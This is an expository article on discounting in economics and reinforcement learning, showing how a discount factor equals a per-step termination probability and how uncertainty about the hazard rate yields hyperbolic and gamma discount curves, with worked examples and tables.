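# Discounting as Termination Probability, and Hyperbolic Discounting from Uncertain Hazard Rates

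## The discount factor and the chance that an episode ends

Discounting means giving a reward less weight the later it arrives. The most common form uses a discount factor, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. The reward is multiplied by γ once for each step of delay, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 counts for 90 one step from now, 81 two steps from now and about 35 ten steps from now. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the model in 1937. Economists use it to describe saving and spending, and computer scientists use it in reinforcement learning, where programs learn which actions lead to more reward.

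People may discount future rewards because they are impatient or because money put aside earns interest. Another reason to discount is that the recipient may die, or stop running if it is a program, before the reward arrives.

An agent that is indifferent to delay itself, but faces a chance of 1−γ at every step that its activity ends for good, ranks its options exactly as it would if it ran forever and discounted by γ. If the agent does not know the chance, averaging over its beliefs gives a discount that falls steeply at first and slowly later. One common prior gives the hyperbolic curve that psychologists fit to the choices of people and pigeons. Understanding that case requires first understanding the simpler one, where the chance is the same at every step and the agent knows it.

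### Agents, rewards and policies

An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a bird or a program. At each step it is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number. The environment then moves to a new state, perhaps at random. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, let the rule depend on the agent's whole history, whereas Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, let it depend only on the current state. This difference doesn't affect anything below. An episode is one run of the agent's activity, from its start until it finishes or something stops it. The value of a policy is the total reward it brings on average, with later rewards discounted if the agent discounts. A Q-value is the value of taking a given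 action first and following the policy from then on.

Suppose an agent runs a machine that yields a reward of 1 per step. Its only decision, made at the start, is whether to refit the machine. Refitting yields nothing for ten steps and 2 per step from then on. If the machine runs forever and the agent does not discount, both policies have an infinite total reward, so the agent can't choose between them by comparing totals. Lattimore and Hutter mention avoiding infinite totals as one purpose of discounting.

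With a discount factor, the totals become finite. Leaving the machine alone is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). Refitting it is worth 2γ^10/(1−γ), since the rewards are twice as large but start ten steps later. Refitting is therefore worth more when γ^10 is above one half, which happens when γ is above about 0.933. At γ = 0.9, the totals are 10 for leaving the machine alone and about 7 for refitting it. At γ = 0.99, they are 100 and about 181.

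### Survival and the hazard rate

Now suppose that rewards are not discounted, but after each one the episode ends with probability p, the stopping chance. The agent always collects the first reward, at delay 0. It collects the reward at delay t only if the episode continues after each of the t earlier rewards, which happens with probability S(t) = (1−p)^t. S is the survival function.

Economists and biologists often work in continuous time, where the matching quantity is the hazard rate, λ (lambda). Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, explain it with a blackbird that waits by a raspberry bush for the fruit to ripen, while a flock of crows may arrive at any moment and eat it all. The hazard rate is the chance that the crows come within the next short interval, given that they have not come yet, divided by the length of that interval. If the rate is a constant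 r, and the berries are worth V and ripen at time T, the bird should value the prospect at e^(−rT)V.

Fedus and colleagues write the same definition as a derivative, λ = −d/dt ln S(t), which is the rate at which the logarithm of survival falls. If λ is constant and S(0) = 1, then S(t) = e^(−λt). One step of delay therefore multiplies survival by e^(−λ) in the continuous version and by 1−p in the discrete one. Setting both equal to γ gives γ = e^(−λ) = 1−p, the conversion that the rest of the subject relies on.

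The hazard rate λ and the per-step stopping probability p are nearly equal when both are small, so they are easy to confuse. But λ can be any positive number, while p cannot exceed 1. For example, a stopping probability of one half per step corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.693.

### Why the two totals are equal

Suppose an agent follows any fixed policy in an environment where episodes never end, and let r_t be the reward, possibly random, that it collects at delay t. Now suppose that after each step a coin flip ends the episode with probability 1−γ, independently of everything the agent and the environment do. Let A_t be 1 if the episode is still running at delay t and 0 if it has ended.

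1. The reward the agent really collects at delay t is A_t · r_t, because it gets r_t if the episode is still running and nothing otherwise. Its total is the sum of A_t · r_t over all t.
2. The expected total is the sum of the expectations, Σ E[A_t · r_t]. Swapping the sum and the expectation is legitimate here because the rewards are bounded and the chance of still running shrinks geometrically.
3. The coin is independent of the rewards, so E[A_t · r_t] = E[A_t] · E[r_t].
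4. E[A_t] is just the probability of still running at delay t, which is S(t) = γ^t.
5. The expected total is therefore Σ γ^t E[r_t]. This is the discounted value of the same policy in the world without stopping.

The chance that the episode might end does not change how the agent behaves before it ends, because the policy is fixed and the coin does not affect what the agent observes while it is running. Any actions the policy would have taken after the end would earn no reward.

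The policy was arbitrary, so the equality holds for every policy. The two agents therefore rank all policies in the same order, with the same differences in value, rather than merely agreeing on which is best. In the machine example, a non-discounting agent with a 10% chance of stopping at each step expects 10 from leaving the machine alone and about 7 from the refit, the same figures as before. The argument also works from any later point. An episode that has lasted fifty steps has the same chance of ending at each future step as one that has just begun, so the agent has no reason to revise its plan merely because the episode is still running.

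Fedus and colleagues prove the equality for Q-values in a slightly different way. They multiply every probability of moving from one state to another by e^(−λ). The probabilities out of a state then add up to γ instead of 1, and the remaining 1−γ is the chance that the episode ends.

A reader who dislikes probabilities that fail to add up to 1 can put the missing part somewhere. Add one extra state, END, which has no exit and pays 0 at every step. From any ordinary state the agent moves as before with probability γ and falls into END with probability 1−γ. Mine, Yamada and Osaki (1970), in *On Terminating Stochastic Games*, treat the end of play in this way, as the arrival at an absorbing state. The equivalence now shows up in the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that may follow it. For a fixed policy with discounting, the equation is

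V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′),

where R(s) is the reward in state s and P(s′|s) the probability of moving from s to s′. With the extra state and no discounting, it is

V(s) = R(s) + Σ γP(s′|s) V(s′) + (1−γ) V(END).

V(END) is 0, so the last term drops out and the equations are identical. The only difference is whether we read γ as multiplying the value of the next state or the probability of reaching it. For the machine left alone, both versions give V = 1 + γV, so V = 1/(1−γ).

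### Shapley's games

In *Stochastic Games*, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley (1953) presented a model in which the game has some probability of ending after each round. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Two players move among a finite number of positions. In position k, the first player picks a row i and the second independently picks a column j, and the second player pays the first an amount a_ij^k. The game then ends with probability s_ij^k or moves to position l with probability p_ij^kl. For each k, i and j, the probability of ending and the probabilities of moving to each position add up to 1.

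Shapley required a stopping probability above zero in every position and for every pair of choices. As the entry *Stochastic game* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics points out, this makes play end with probability 1 and keeps the expected payments finite. If no single payment exceeds M and every stopping probability is at least s, the expected total is at most M + (1−s)M + (1−s)²M + … = M/s.

Shapley then proved that the values Φ^k of starting in each position k are the only solution of

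Φ^k = val(a_ij^k + Σ_l p_ij^kl Φ^l),

where "val" stands for the value of a one-shot game with those payments. There is no discount factor anywhere in this equation. The probabilities of going on add up to less than 1, and the shortfall does all the discounting. Both players also have optimal strategies that depend only on the current position and ignore how play got there. Gujar's lecture slides, also titled *Stochastic Games*, draw out the link: with a single position and the same stopping chance s for every pair of choices, the model becomes an endlessly repeated game with a discount factor of 1−s. If the second player has only one choice in each position, it becomes dynamic programming, the single-agent problem.

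Shapley's model is more general than the equivalence proved above in that its chance of stopping can depend on what the players do.

### Converting between the measures

The table gives the conversions for three common values of γ.

| Discount factor γ | Stopping chance per step, 1−γ | Hazard rate per step, −ln γ | Expected steps, 1/(1−γ) | Half-life in steps, ln 2/λ | Steps until the weight is 1% |
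|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.10536 | 10 | 6.6 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.01005 | 100 | 69 | 458 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.0010005 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 |

Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 changes it by less than one per cent but makes the expected episode ten times as long. This is a good reason to think about the chance of stopping or the horizon when choosing a discount factor.

The expected number of steps is the average number of rewards the agent collects, including the certain one at the start. The half-life is the delay at which the probability of survival, and so the weight of a reward, has fallen to one half. It is shorter than the average length because a few very long episodes pull the average up. In the machine example, a refit that stops income for ten steps and then doubles it is worthwhile if the half-life is longer than ten steps.

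The figure 1/(1−γ) also serves as the effective horizon, a rough guide to how many steps ahead rewards still matter to a choice. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away, at the horizon, keeps 37% of its weight, and if the machine runs untouched, the rewards from that point on supply 37% of the machine's total value. A reward 300 steps away keeps about 5% of its weight, so a large enough reward at that distance can still change a decision.

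These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how long a step is. If a step lasts one second and γ is 0.99, the hazard rate is 0.01005 per second. If the agent instead acts ten times a second in the same world, the hazard rate per second stays the same, so the discount factor per step must become 0.99^(1/10), or about 0.999, and the machine's reward per step must fall from 1 to 0.1. The expected length is still about 100 seconds, but it now spans nearly a thousand steps.

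A programmer who shortens the step without adjusting γ changes the agent's objective. With γ still at 0.99, the expected episode length shrinks to ten seconds. The ten-second refit now takes 100 steps, and 0.99^100 is about 0.37. That is below one half, so an agent that used to refit the machine no longer does so, although the machine has not changed.

A step of length h has γ = e^(−λh). For short steps, the stopping chance is close to λh, which is proportional to the step length. *Limit Value in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Vanishing Stage Duration* (Novikov, 2024) uses the same scaling in Shapley-style games, where payoffs and the probabilities of leaving a state are both proportional to the stage length h. As h goes to zero, these games approximate games in continuous time. For long steps, proportional scaling overstates the stopping chance. A chance of 1% per hour comes to 1 − 0.99^24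 = 21.4% per day, not 24%, because an episode can end only once.

### Impatience on top of risk

An agent may be both impatient and mortal. The economist Menahem Yaari worked out this case for consumers in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965), where he asked how a person should spread spending over a life of unknown length. The idea that uncertain survival might justify discounting was already old, but it lacked a worked-out theory. Barro and Friedman (1977), in *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, cite Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk for the idea, writing in 1891. *My Lunch with Professor Menahem Yaari*, a column on retirement finance, quotes the opening lines of Yaari's paper, in which he complains that Alfred Marshall and Irving Fisher both knew of the problem but had not explained how a rational consumer would respond to it.

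Bommier (2007), in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, gives Yaari's formula for expected lifetime utility as

∫ S(t) α(t) u(c(t)) dt.

Here c(t) is consumption at age t and u(c) is the satisfaction it brings. The function α(t) is pure time preference, meaning how much less the person would care about later satisfaction even if certain to be alive for it. Bommier starts with a life of known length T, whose utility is the integral of α(t)u(c(t)) from 0 to T, and then averages over T. Satisfaction at age t counts if and only if the person lives past t, so its weight in the average is α(t) times the probability of living past t. This is the same reasoning as in the proof above, and it does not require a constant hazard, since S can have any shape.

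So survival and time preference multiply, and their rates add. An agent with a pure discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of stopping at each step has an overall factor of 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801. Its effective horizon is about 50 steps, compared with 100 for either one alone. An observer can infer only the product from its choices. The same factor could come from pure impatience with no risk of stopping, or from a 1.99% stopping chance with no impatience. Telling these apart requires changing the risk and seeing whether the agent's choices change. According to Bommier, as of 2007 no empirical study had tested Yaari's model using differences in mortality between people.

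If someone chooses γ = 0.99 to represent a 1% chance of stopping at each step, and then puts the agent in an environment where episodes already end at that rate, an agent that plans with both the discount and the termination probability counts the same risk twice.

The survival weights in Yaari's formula apply to utility, and insurance can offset them, so mortal people should not always spend early. Barro and Friedman consider a consumer who receives one dollar now and repays 1/(1−p) dollars in the next period only if still alive, where p is the chance of dying in between. With such fair contracts, the survival probabilities appear in both the budget constraint and expected utility, and they cancel. If the interest rate is zero and the consumer has no pure time preference, the best plan is to consume the same amount in every period of life. Without such contracts, Yaari's consumer lowers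 consumption with age. The equivalence between γ and a stopping chance concerns rewards that an agent cannot trade in this way, such as the machine's reward at step 50, which the agent has nobody to sell to.

### What the equivalence requires

Treating γ as a survival probability assumes that rewards after the episode ends count for nothing. In Lattimore and Hutter's justification of geometric discounting, for example, the agent dies with probability 1−γ at each step and does not care about the future after its death. This assumption is slightly stricter than necessary. If the end always brings the same lump sum, whatever the agent did earlier, every policy gains the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. But a parent may care how much the children inherit, which depends on the parent's earlier choices. Weighting the parent's own rewards by γ^t can then rank the options incorrectly.

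The stopping chance also has to be the same at every step. Human mortality rises with age after childhood, so the survival weights for a person are still correct, but no single γ reproduces them. The agent has to know the chance, because an agent that is unsure of it has to average several geometric curves, and that average is not geometric. The agent's actions also must not affect the chance, or step 3 of the proof fails. For example, if refitting the machine made it more likely to blow up, the two policies would need different discount factors.

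Finally, the agent must care only about the expected total, because the average is all the two set-ups share. If the agent leaves the machine alone at γ = 0.9 with no stopping, the discounted total is always 10. With a 10% stopping chance and no discounting, one episode in ten brings a single reward, just over half bring seven or fewer, and about 4% bring more than thirty. The average is still 10, but the standard deviation is √γ/(1−γ), or about 9.5. At γ = 0.99, the refit is worth 181 under either description, but with real stopping it has a 9.6% chance of yielding nothing.

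An agent that dislikes this spread discounts by more than the hazard rate. Suppose there is an even chance of stopping after the first step. One plan pays 1 now and 1 at the next step, and another pays nothing now and 3 at the next step. Both have an expected total of 1.5. Let the agent value a total by its square root, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before. The first plan is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 1.41 = 1.21, and the second is worth ½ × 1.73 = 0.87. The agent prefers the first plan even though it knows the stopping chance exactly and has no impatience of its own.

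Bommier proves the general result for agents who have no pure time preference but are averse to risk over their lifetime total. As long as they value being alive, their discount rate exceeds the hazard rate and rises with their risk aversion. Intuitively, people who cannot avoid the risk of dying young want some good things early to avoid a life that is both short and poor. Bommier also shows that, under a given mortality pattern, such agents can match the behavior of any of Yaari's consumers with a positive discount rate as closely as one likes. A person who discounts more steeply than mortality alone would justify may therefore be either impatient or risk-averse.

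## Deriving a discount function when the hazard rate is uncertain

An agent rarely knows its stopping chance exactly. The owner of the machine might think that it fails about once in 100 steps, but allow that the true figure could be once in 50 or once in 1,000. To find the right discount function for such an agent, write down a prior over the hazard rate, meaning a probability for each possible value of λ before the episode begins. Then average the survival function e^(−λt) over that prior:

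S(t) = ∫ f(λ) e^(−λt) dλ,

where f(λ) is the density of the prior. S(t) is the probability, given everything the agent believes at the start, that the episode is still running at delay t. It is therefore the weight that a reward at that delay should get.

The proof for a known hazard rate needs almost no change. For each value of λ, a policy's expected total reward is Σ e^(−λt) E[r_t]. Averaging over λ replaces e^(−λt) with S(t) and does not change E[r_t], as long as the hazard rate is independent of the rewards. Fedus and colleagues state the result for Q-values in an environment that draws a hidden hazard rate at the start of each episode.

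Averaging over the unknown stopping rate produces a non-geometric discount only if the same rate applies at every step. Suppose the stopping chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the environment draws a new value at each step, the agent survives each step with probability 1/2, whatever happened before. The discount is then geometric, and the agent's chance of surviving ten steps is (1/2)^10, or about 0.001. If the environment instead draws one value at the start and keeps it, the chance of surviving ten steps is 1/11, or about 0.09.

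### Sozou's exponential prior

In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou showed that one simple prior gives exactly the hyperbolic curve. The prior is an exponential distribution, f(λ) = (1/k)e^(−λ/k), which has mean k. Under it, low hazard rates are more likely than high ones, and no rate is too high to be possible. The derivation takes three lines:

1. Put the prior into the average: S(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ, with λ running from 0 to infinity.
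2. Combine the exponents: S(t) = (1/k) ∫ e^(−λ(1/k + t)) dλ.
3. The integral of e^(−aλ) from 0 to infinity is 1/a, so S(t) = (1/k) × 1/(1/k + t) = 1/(1+kt).

The steepness k of the hyperbola is the agent's mean hazard rate. Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007) point out in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* that Sozou also has to assume that a delayed reward is worth its expected value, with no further discount for impatience.

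If the mean hazard is 0.01 per step, a reward 10 steps away has a hyperbolic weight of 0.909, while an agent that knows the rate to be 0.01 gives it a nearly equal weight of 0.905. At 100 steps, the weights are 1/(1+1) = 0.50 and e^(−1) = 0.37. At 1,000 steps, they are 0.09 and 0.000045, a ratio of about 2,000.

Uncertainty makes this agent more patient at every delay than an agent facing a known hazard with the same mean. The impatience about the near future that people usually associate with hyperbolic discounting appears when we compare the agent with a different geometric curve. If we choose the known hazard so that the two curves agree at 100 steps, which takes a rate of about 0.0069, the hyperbolic agent gives less weight to a reward at 50 steps (0.67 against 0.71) and far more to one at 1,000 steps (0.09 against 0.001).

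### Why averaging flattens the tail

Suppose the machine comes from one of two factories, and the owner does not know which. Machines from the good factory have a hazard rate of 0.001, and those from the bad factory have a hazard rate of 0.019. The two factories are equally likely, so the mean hazard rate is again 0.01.

At 100 steps, a good machine has a 90% chance of still running and a bad one 15%. The average is 53%, and the good machine contributes 86% of it. At 1,000 steps, a good machine has a 37% chance and a bad one about 6 in a billion. The average is 18%, and the good machine contributes almost all of it. One more step of delay then reduces a reward's weight by about 0.1%, compared with about 1% for the first step.

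The same thing happens with any prior. The discount rate at delay t is an average of the possible hazard rates, each weighted by its prior probability times e^(−λt). As t grows, the weights on high rates shrink fastest. *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (Weitzman, 1998) shows, for interest rates, that the averaged rate falls at a speed equal to the variance of the rates under these weights. If the agent is certain of the rate, the variance is zero and the discount is geometric. For Sozou's prior, the averaged rate is k/(1+kt). With k = 0.01, it starts at 1% per step and falls to 0.5% at 100 steps and 0.09% at 1,000.

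### Counting in steps

In discrete time, the agent needs a prior over the stopping chance p, which lies between 0 and 1. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution with parameters 1 and b, whose density is b(1−p)^(b−1). Its mean is 1/(1+b), so a larger b means a safer environment. The chance of surviving t steps is

S(t) = ∫ b(1−p)^(b−1) (1−p)^t dp = b/(b+t),

with p running from 0 to 1. For a mean stopping chance of 0.01, b is 99. The weight is then 99/199, or about 0.50, at 100 steps and 99/1,099, or 0.09, at 1,000.

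Setting b = 1/k turns b/(b+t) into 1/(1+kt), the same function as before. The underlying belief is also the same. If λ has an exponential distribution with mean k, the stopping chance p = 1 − e^(−λ) exceeds x with probability (1−x)^(1/k), so p has a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 1/k.

When b = 1, the prior is uniform, so every stopping probability is equally likely, and the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The first step of delay halves a reward's weight, and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) notes that the tenth step multiplies it by 10/11.

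Marketing researchers use the general form of this model, in which the Beta distribution has parameters a and b, to predict how long customers stay. Fader and Hardie (2007), in *How to Project Customer Retention*, assume that each customer has a fixed chance of cancelling at the end of every period, and that this chance differs between customers. They fitted the model to the first seven years of data on two groups of subscribers and predicted how many would remain after twelve years. The predictions were too high by 4% and 2%. Exponential curves fitted to the same seven years gave predictions that were too low by 30% and 54%, because they assume a constant cancellation rate and the actual rate fell over time.

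The averaging here is the same as for an agent's prior, although the spread in these data comes from real differences between customers rather than uncertainty about a single hazard rate. The good fit does not prove that each customer's chance of leaving is constant, because customers who grow more loyal with time would also produce a flattening curve. Fader and Hardie mention an extension of the model that allows for this.

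### Which prior to choose

Averaging e^(−λt) over a prior gives the prior's Laplace transform, which is well known for common distributions. The table gives four cases, with numbers for a mean hazard rate k of 0.01. The gamma distribution has a standard deviation of k/√c, so a larger shape parameter c means the agent is more certain of the hazard rate.

| Prior over the hazard rate, with mean k | Discount function | Weight at 100 steps | Weight at 1,000 steps | Expected lifetime in steps |
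|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single known rate | e^(−kt) | 0.37 | 0.000045 | 100 |
| Exponential | 1/(1+kt) | 0.50 | 0.09 | infinite |
| Uniform from 0 to 2k | (1−e^(−2kt))/(2kt) | 0.43 | 0.05 | infinite |
| Gamma, shape c | 1/(1+kt/c)^c | | | c/(k(c−1)) if c > 1, otherwise infinite |
| Gamma, c = 0.5 | | 0.58 | 0.22 | infinite |
| Gamma, c = 2 | | 0.44 | 0.028 | 200 |
| Gamma, c = 10 | | 0.39 | 0.001 | 111 |

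The gamma family includes two of the other rows. At c = 1 it is the exponential prior. As c grows, the prior narrows around k and the discount approaches e^(−kt). *Why wait?* (2026) identifies the gamma family's discount curves with the "generalized hyperbola" that the economists George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec proposed for human choices. If an agent discounts exactly hyperbolically and has a gamma prior over the hazard rate, that prior's standard deviation equals its mean.

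The mean of the prior sets how steeply the curve falls at the start, and the variance sets how quickly it begins to flatten. At long delays, the curve depends on how much probability the prior puts on hazard rates close to zero, where the agent usually has the least evidence. The uniform prior in the table stops at 0.02, while the exponential prior has no upper limit. Their weights at 1,000 steps still differ by less than a factor of two, because both priors put a good deal of probability near zero.

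Sometimes the agent knows that the hazard rate has a minimum above zero. For example, a machine may have one part that fails at a known rate of 0.001 and others whose failure rate is uncertain. If the uncertain rate has an exponential prior with mean 0.009, the discount function is e^(−0.001t)/(1+0.009t). At 100 steps its value is 0.48, close to the pure hyperbola. At 1,000 steps it is 0.037, less than half the hyperbola's value, and from there the known rate accounts for a growing share of the decline. An agent may instead give some probability to never being stopped. If that probability is 1%, the weight of a reward never falls below 0.01, however distant the reward.

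A practical way to choose a gamma prior is to ask for two survival probabilities and fit the prior to them, since they are easier to estimate than the distribution of λ. Suppose the agent gives itself a 50% chance of lasting 100 steps and a 2% chance of lasting 1,000. The fitted prior has c of about 3.15 and a mean hazard of about 0.0078, and the expected lifetime is about 190 steps. If the second probability had been 1 in 11, c would have been exactly 1 and the expected lifetime infinite.

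A uniform prior over the stopping chance depends on the length of a step, so it is not a neutral way to express ignorance. It gives the agent an even chance of being stopped within one step, whether a step is a second or an hour. An agent that knows nothing about its hazard has no reason to hold either belief. An exponential prior over λ does not have this problem once the agent has fixed the mean, because a mean of k per second is the same as 60k per minute.

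A prior over constant hazard rates cannot represent a hazard rate that grows with time, because the averaged rate can only fall or stay level. For example, an agent that knows it will be stopped right after step 50 should give full weight to rewards up to and including that step and none to later ones. To cover such cases, Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023), in *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, start from a distribution over episode lengths instead of a hazard rate. The weight of the reward at a given step is then the probability that the episode lasts at least that long.

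Inferring an agent's belief about the hazard rate from its discount curve is much less secure than deriving the curve from the belief. Takahashi and colleagues give an alternative in which the hazard rate has a single value, λ, but the agent perceives a delay D as α ln(1+βD), so long delays feel compressed. Substituting this perceived delay for t in e^(−λt) gives 1/(1+βD)^(αλ), which is in the same family of curves that the gamma prior produces. An observer who saw only the curve couldn't tell whether the agent was unsure of the hazard rate or had a distorted sense of time.

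### Infinite expected lifetimes

For a gamma prior, the expected lifetime is the area under 1/(1+kt/c)^c, which is finite only if c is greater than 1. Exact hyperbolic discounting has c = 1, so an agent with Sozou's prior has an infinite expected lifetime even though it is certain to be stopped eventually.

This happens because very long episodes do not become rare fast enough. With k = 0.01, the chance of lasting 1,000 steps is about 9%, of lasting 10,000 about 1%, and of lasting 100,000 about 0.1%. Each tenfold increase in length is about ten times less likely, so it adds roughly the same amount to the average, about 230 steps. The average therefore grows without limit, but very slowly. Counting only the first thousand steps of each episode gives 240, and counting the first million gives about 920.

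With an infinite lifetime, leaving the machine alone and refitting it both have infinite total value to a hyperbolic agent, which is the difficulty discounting was supposed to remove. The agent could compare the running totals instead. With k = 0.01, the refit's running total becomes larger soon after step 20 and its lead then grows without limit, so most people would accept the refit as the better choice. But choosing this way requires an additional rule for comparing infinite streams, and such a rule may not rank every pair of policies.

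Fedus and colleagues deal with this by considering only environments in which the values stay finite. Mandal and colleagues require the discount weights to have a finite sum, which amounts to requiring a finite average episode length. This condition excludes 1/(1+h), where h is the step number, but permits h raised to any power below −1.

The divergence matters when rewards go on indefinitely. It makes no difference to a choice between single rewards, such as one payment tomorrow and another next month, or in an environment that ends after a known number of steps. A slightly more confident prior is enough to remove it. Raising c from 1 to 1.1 while keeping the mean hazard at 0.01 changes the weight at 100 steps only from 0.50 to 0.49 and the weight at 1,000 steps from 0.09 to 0.08, but the expected lifetime falls from infinite to 1,100 steps. Since the two curves are so close, it would be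 hard to tell from an agent's choices over ordinary delays whether its c is above 1.

In the Beta model of the subscriber data, the parameter a plays the role of c, and Fader and Hardie fitted values of about 0.7 for both groups. They define a customer's expected tenure as the sum of S(t) over all periods, which is infinite when a is below 1. The model predicts retention well across twelve years, but the infinite sum depends on its far tail, where nobody has observed any customers. Their formula for a customer's monetary value stays finite because it also discounts by an interest rate.

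### Weitzman and the lowest discount rate

Economists found the same mathematics while working out how much to spend now to prevent damage centuries away. At a constant discount rate of 5%, £1 in 100 years is worth less than a penny today, and at 1% it is worth about 37 pence. Whether a climate policy looks worthwhile can therefore depend on the discount rate.

Weitzman (1998) assumed that nobody knows what return capital will earn in the distant future. Each scenario has a probability and an interest rate, which determines a discount factor for every date. He argued for averaging the factors rather than the rates. At more distant dates, the scenario with the lowest rate makes up more of the average, so the effective rate, meaning the single rate that gives the same average factor, falls towards the lowest possible rate. *Declining Discount Rates* (Cropper, Freeman and colleagues, 2014) gives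 an example in which the rate is either 1% or 7%, with equal probability. The effective rate is 3.96% for a payment one year away, 1.69% at 100 years and 1.17% at 400. Weitzman noted that an unpublished 1996 paper by Omar Azfar, *Rationalizing Hyperbolic Discounting*, had a very similar structure.

Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, took the probabilities from a survey that asked 2,160 economists what rate they would use for projects to combat climate change. According to Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, the answers ranged from −3% to 27%, and their distribution closely resembled a gamma distribution. Fitting a gamma distribution to the positive answers gives a shape parameter of 2.54 and an effective rate that falls from 4.00% at one year to 2.41% at 100 years and 1.27% at 400. The formula is the one in the gamma row of the table, with the interest rate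 in place of the hazard rate. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) explains that the effective rate falls because respondents with high rates give the distant future almost no weight, so the patient ones determine how much it counts.

Freeman and Groom object that the survey question was ambiguous, so some economists may have given an ethical view about future generations while others forecast a market rate. Asking more people doesn't resolve ethical disagreements, so averaging the discount factors can make sense. But if everyone is estimating the same number, their errors partly cancel, and the remaining uncertainty is much smaller than the spread of the answers. The 400-year rate is 32% of the short-term rate if the answers are ethical views, and 72% if they are forecasts that contain only as much information as twelve independent experts would provide. The estimated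 damage from a tonne of carbon is three times as high in the first case as in the second.

If ten engineers each estimate the failure rate of one machine, the owner's prior over that rate should usually be narrower than the spread of their estimates, which makes the discount function closer to a geometric one. But if machines differ in their failure rates and the owner does not know which kind this one is, the prior should include the full spread of those rates.

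### How an uncertain rate differs from uncertain survival

When discounting reflects the chance of survival, the survival curves are clearly what to average. They are probabilities, so by the law of total probability, their average is the agent's overall chance of collecting the reward.

It is less obvious how to average an interest rate, which is a rate of exchange between money now and money later. One could instead invest £1 today and average what it grows to. At 1% or 7% with equal probability, the average after 100 years is about £550, which corresponds to a constant rate of 6.3%. Over longer periods this rate approaches the highest possible rate, not the lowest. Gollier and Weitzman (2010), in *How should the distant future be discounted when discount rates are uncertain?*, conclude that the effective rate does decline towards its lowest value once people adjust their spending to the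 rates they face. Gollier (2016), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, argues that no standard preferences support Weitzman's rule in general, although Britain, France and Norway use it to evaluate long-term policies.

Part of the reason is that a high hazard rate and a high interest rate have different consequences. If the hazard rate turns out to be high, the agent probably won't exist at step 1,000 to use a reward, whereas if the interest rate turns out to be high, people will still be alive in 400 years and may well be rich. The value of an extra pound to them depends on how rich they are, and the average of the discount factors leaves this out.

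Both arguments require the uncertain rate to persist. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) makes this point about interest rates and uses two centuries of American data to estimate the effect. A persistent interest rate is the economic counterpart of a stopping probability that the environment draws once and then keeps fixed. But people can learn about interest rates by watching markets, whereas an agent learns about its own hazard rate by continuing to run. Dasgupta and Maskin object that this learning should make the agent more patient as a reward approaches, not less.

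## Updating the discount function as the agent survives

In the two-factory example, a machine's survival for 100 steps raises the probability that it came from the good factory from 50% to 86%, by Bayes' rule. The owner's mean estimate of its hazard rate falls from 0.01 to about 0.0035, although the machine itself has not changed.

The same rule works for any prior. After surviving to age a, the agent multiplies the prior density at each hazard rate λ by e^(−λa), the probability of surviving that long at that rate, and rescales the result to integrate to 1. It then weights a reward t steps ahead by S(a+t)/S(a), the probability of surviving t more steps given survival to age a.

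For Sozou's exponential prior with mean k, the update takes three lines:

1. The new density is proportional to e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λa) = e^(−λ(1/k + a)).
2. This is another exponential distribution, with mean 1/(1/k + a) = k/(1+ka).
3. The discount function is therefore another hyperbola, whose steepness has fallen from k to k/(1+ka).

With k = 0.01, the steepness falls to 0.005 at age 100 and about 0.0009 at age 1,000. The agent's median remaining life, 1/k + a, rises from 100 steps at the start to 200 at age 100 and 1,100 at age 1,000. In discrete time, surviving a steps updates a Beta prior with parameters 1 and b to one with parameters 1 and b + a. An agent that starts with a uniform prior over the stopping chance assigns probability 1/2 to stopping at the first step and, after surviving a steps, 1/(a+2) to stopping at the next.

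A gamma prior with shape c keeps its shape while its mean falls to k/(1+ka/c). If c is above 1, the expected remaining life is finite and grows in a straight line with age:

c/(k(c−1)) + a/(c−1).

For k = 0.01 and c = 2, the agent's expected remaining life is 200 + a steps, so each step survived adds a full step to it. For c = 10, it is 111 + a/9, because an agent that starts out surer of its hazard rate learns less from surviving. However long the agent survives, the standard deviation of its belief about the hazard rate stays at 1/√c of the mean, so survival alone lowers the estimate without making it more precise relative to its mean. To get a relatively more precise estimate, the agent would have to see how long other episodes last.

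The original discount curve already accounts for this learning. The hyperbolic agent initially discounts a reward at delay t at the rate k/(1+kt), which equals the hazard rate it will expect after surviving t steps.

### One choice, three agents

Lattimore and Hutter illustrate a change of mind with a choice between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. Three agents face this choice, and each discounts future money only because it might stop running before it can collect. All three start with an exponential prior whose mean is 0.25 a day.

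The first agent uses a sliding discount function, which gives a reward t days from now the weight 1/(1+0.25t) no matter how long the agent has already survived. The second agent starts with the same function but updates it as it survives. The third agent believes that the environment draws a new hazard rate from the prior every day, so it always puts its chance of surviving any one day at 1/(1+0.25) = 0.8 and therefore discounts exponentially.

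| Value of the 100 and of the 110, as seen from | Day 0 | Day 24 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding hyperbola | 11.8 and 12.6 | 40 and 40 | 100 and 88 |
| Updated hyperbola | 11.8 and 12.6 | 82 and 88 | 100 and 107 |
| Hazard redrawn daily | 0.12 and 0.11 | 26 and 23 | 100 and 88 |

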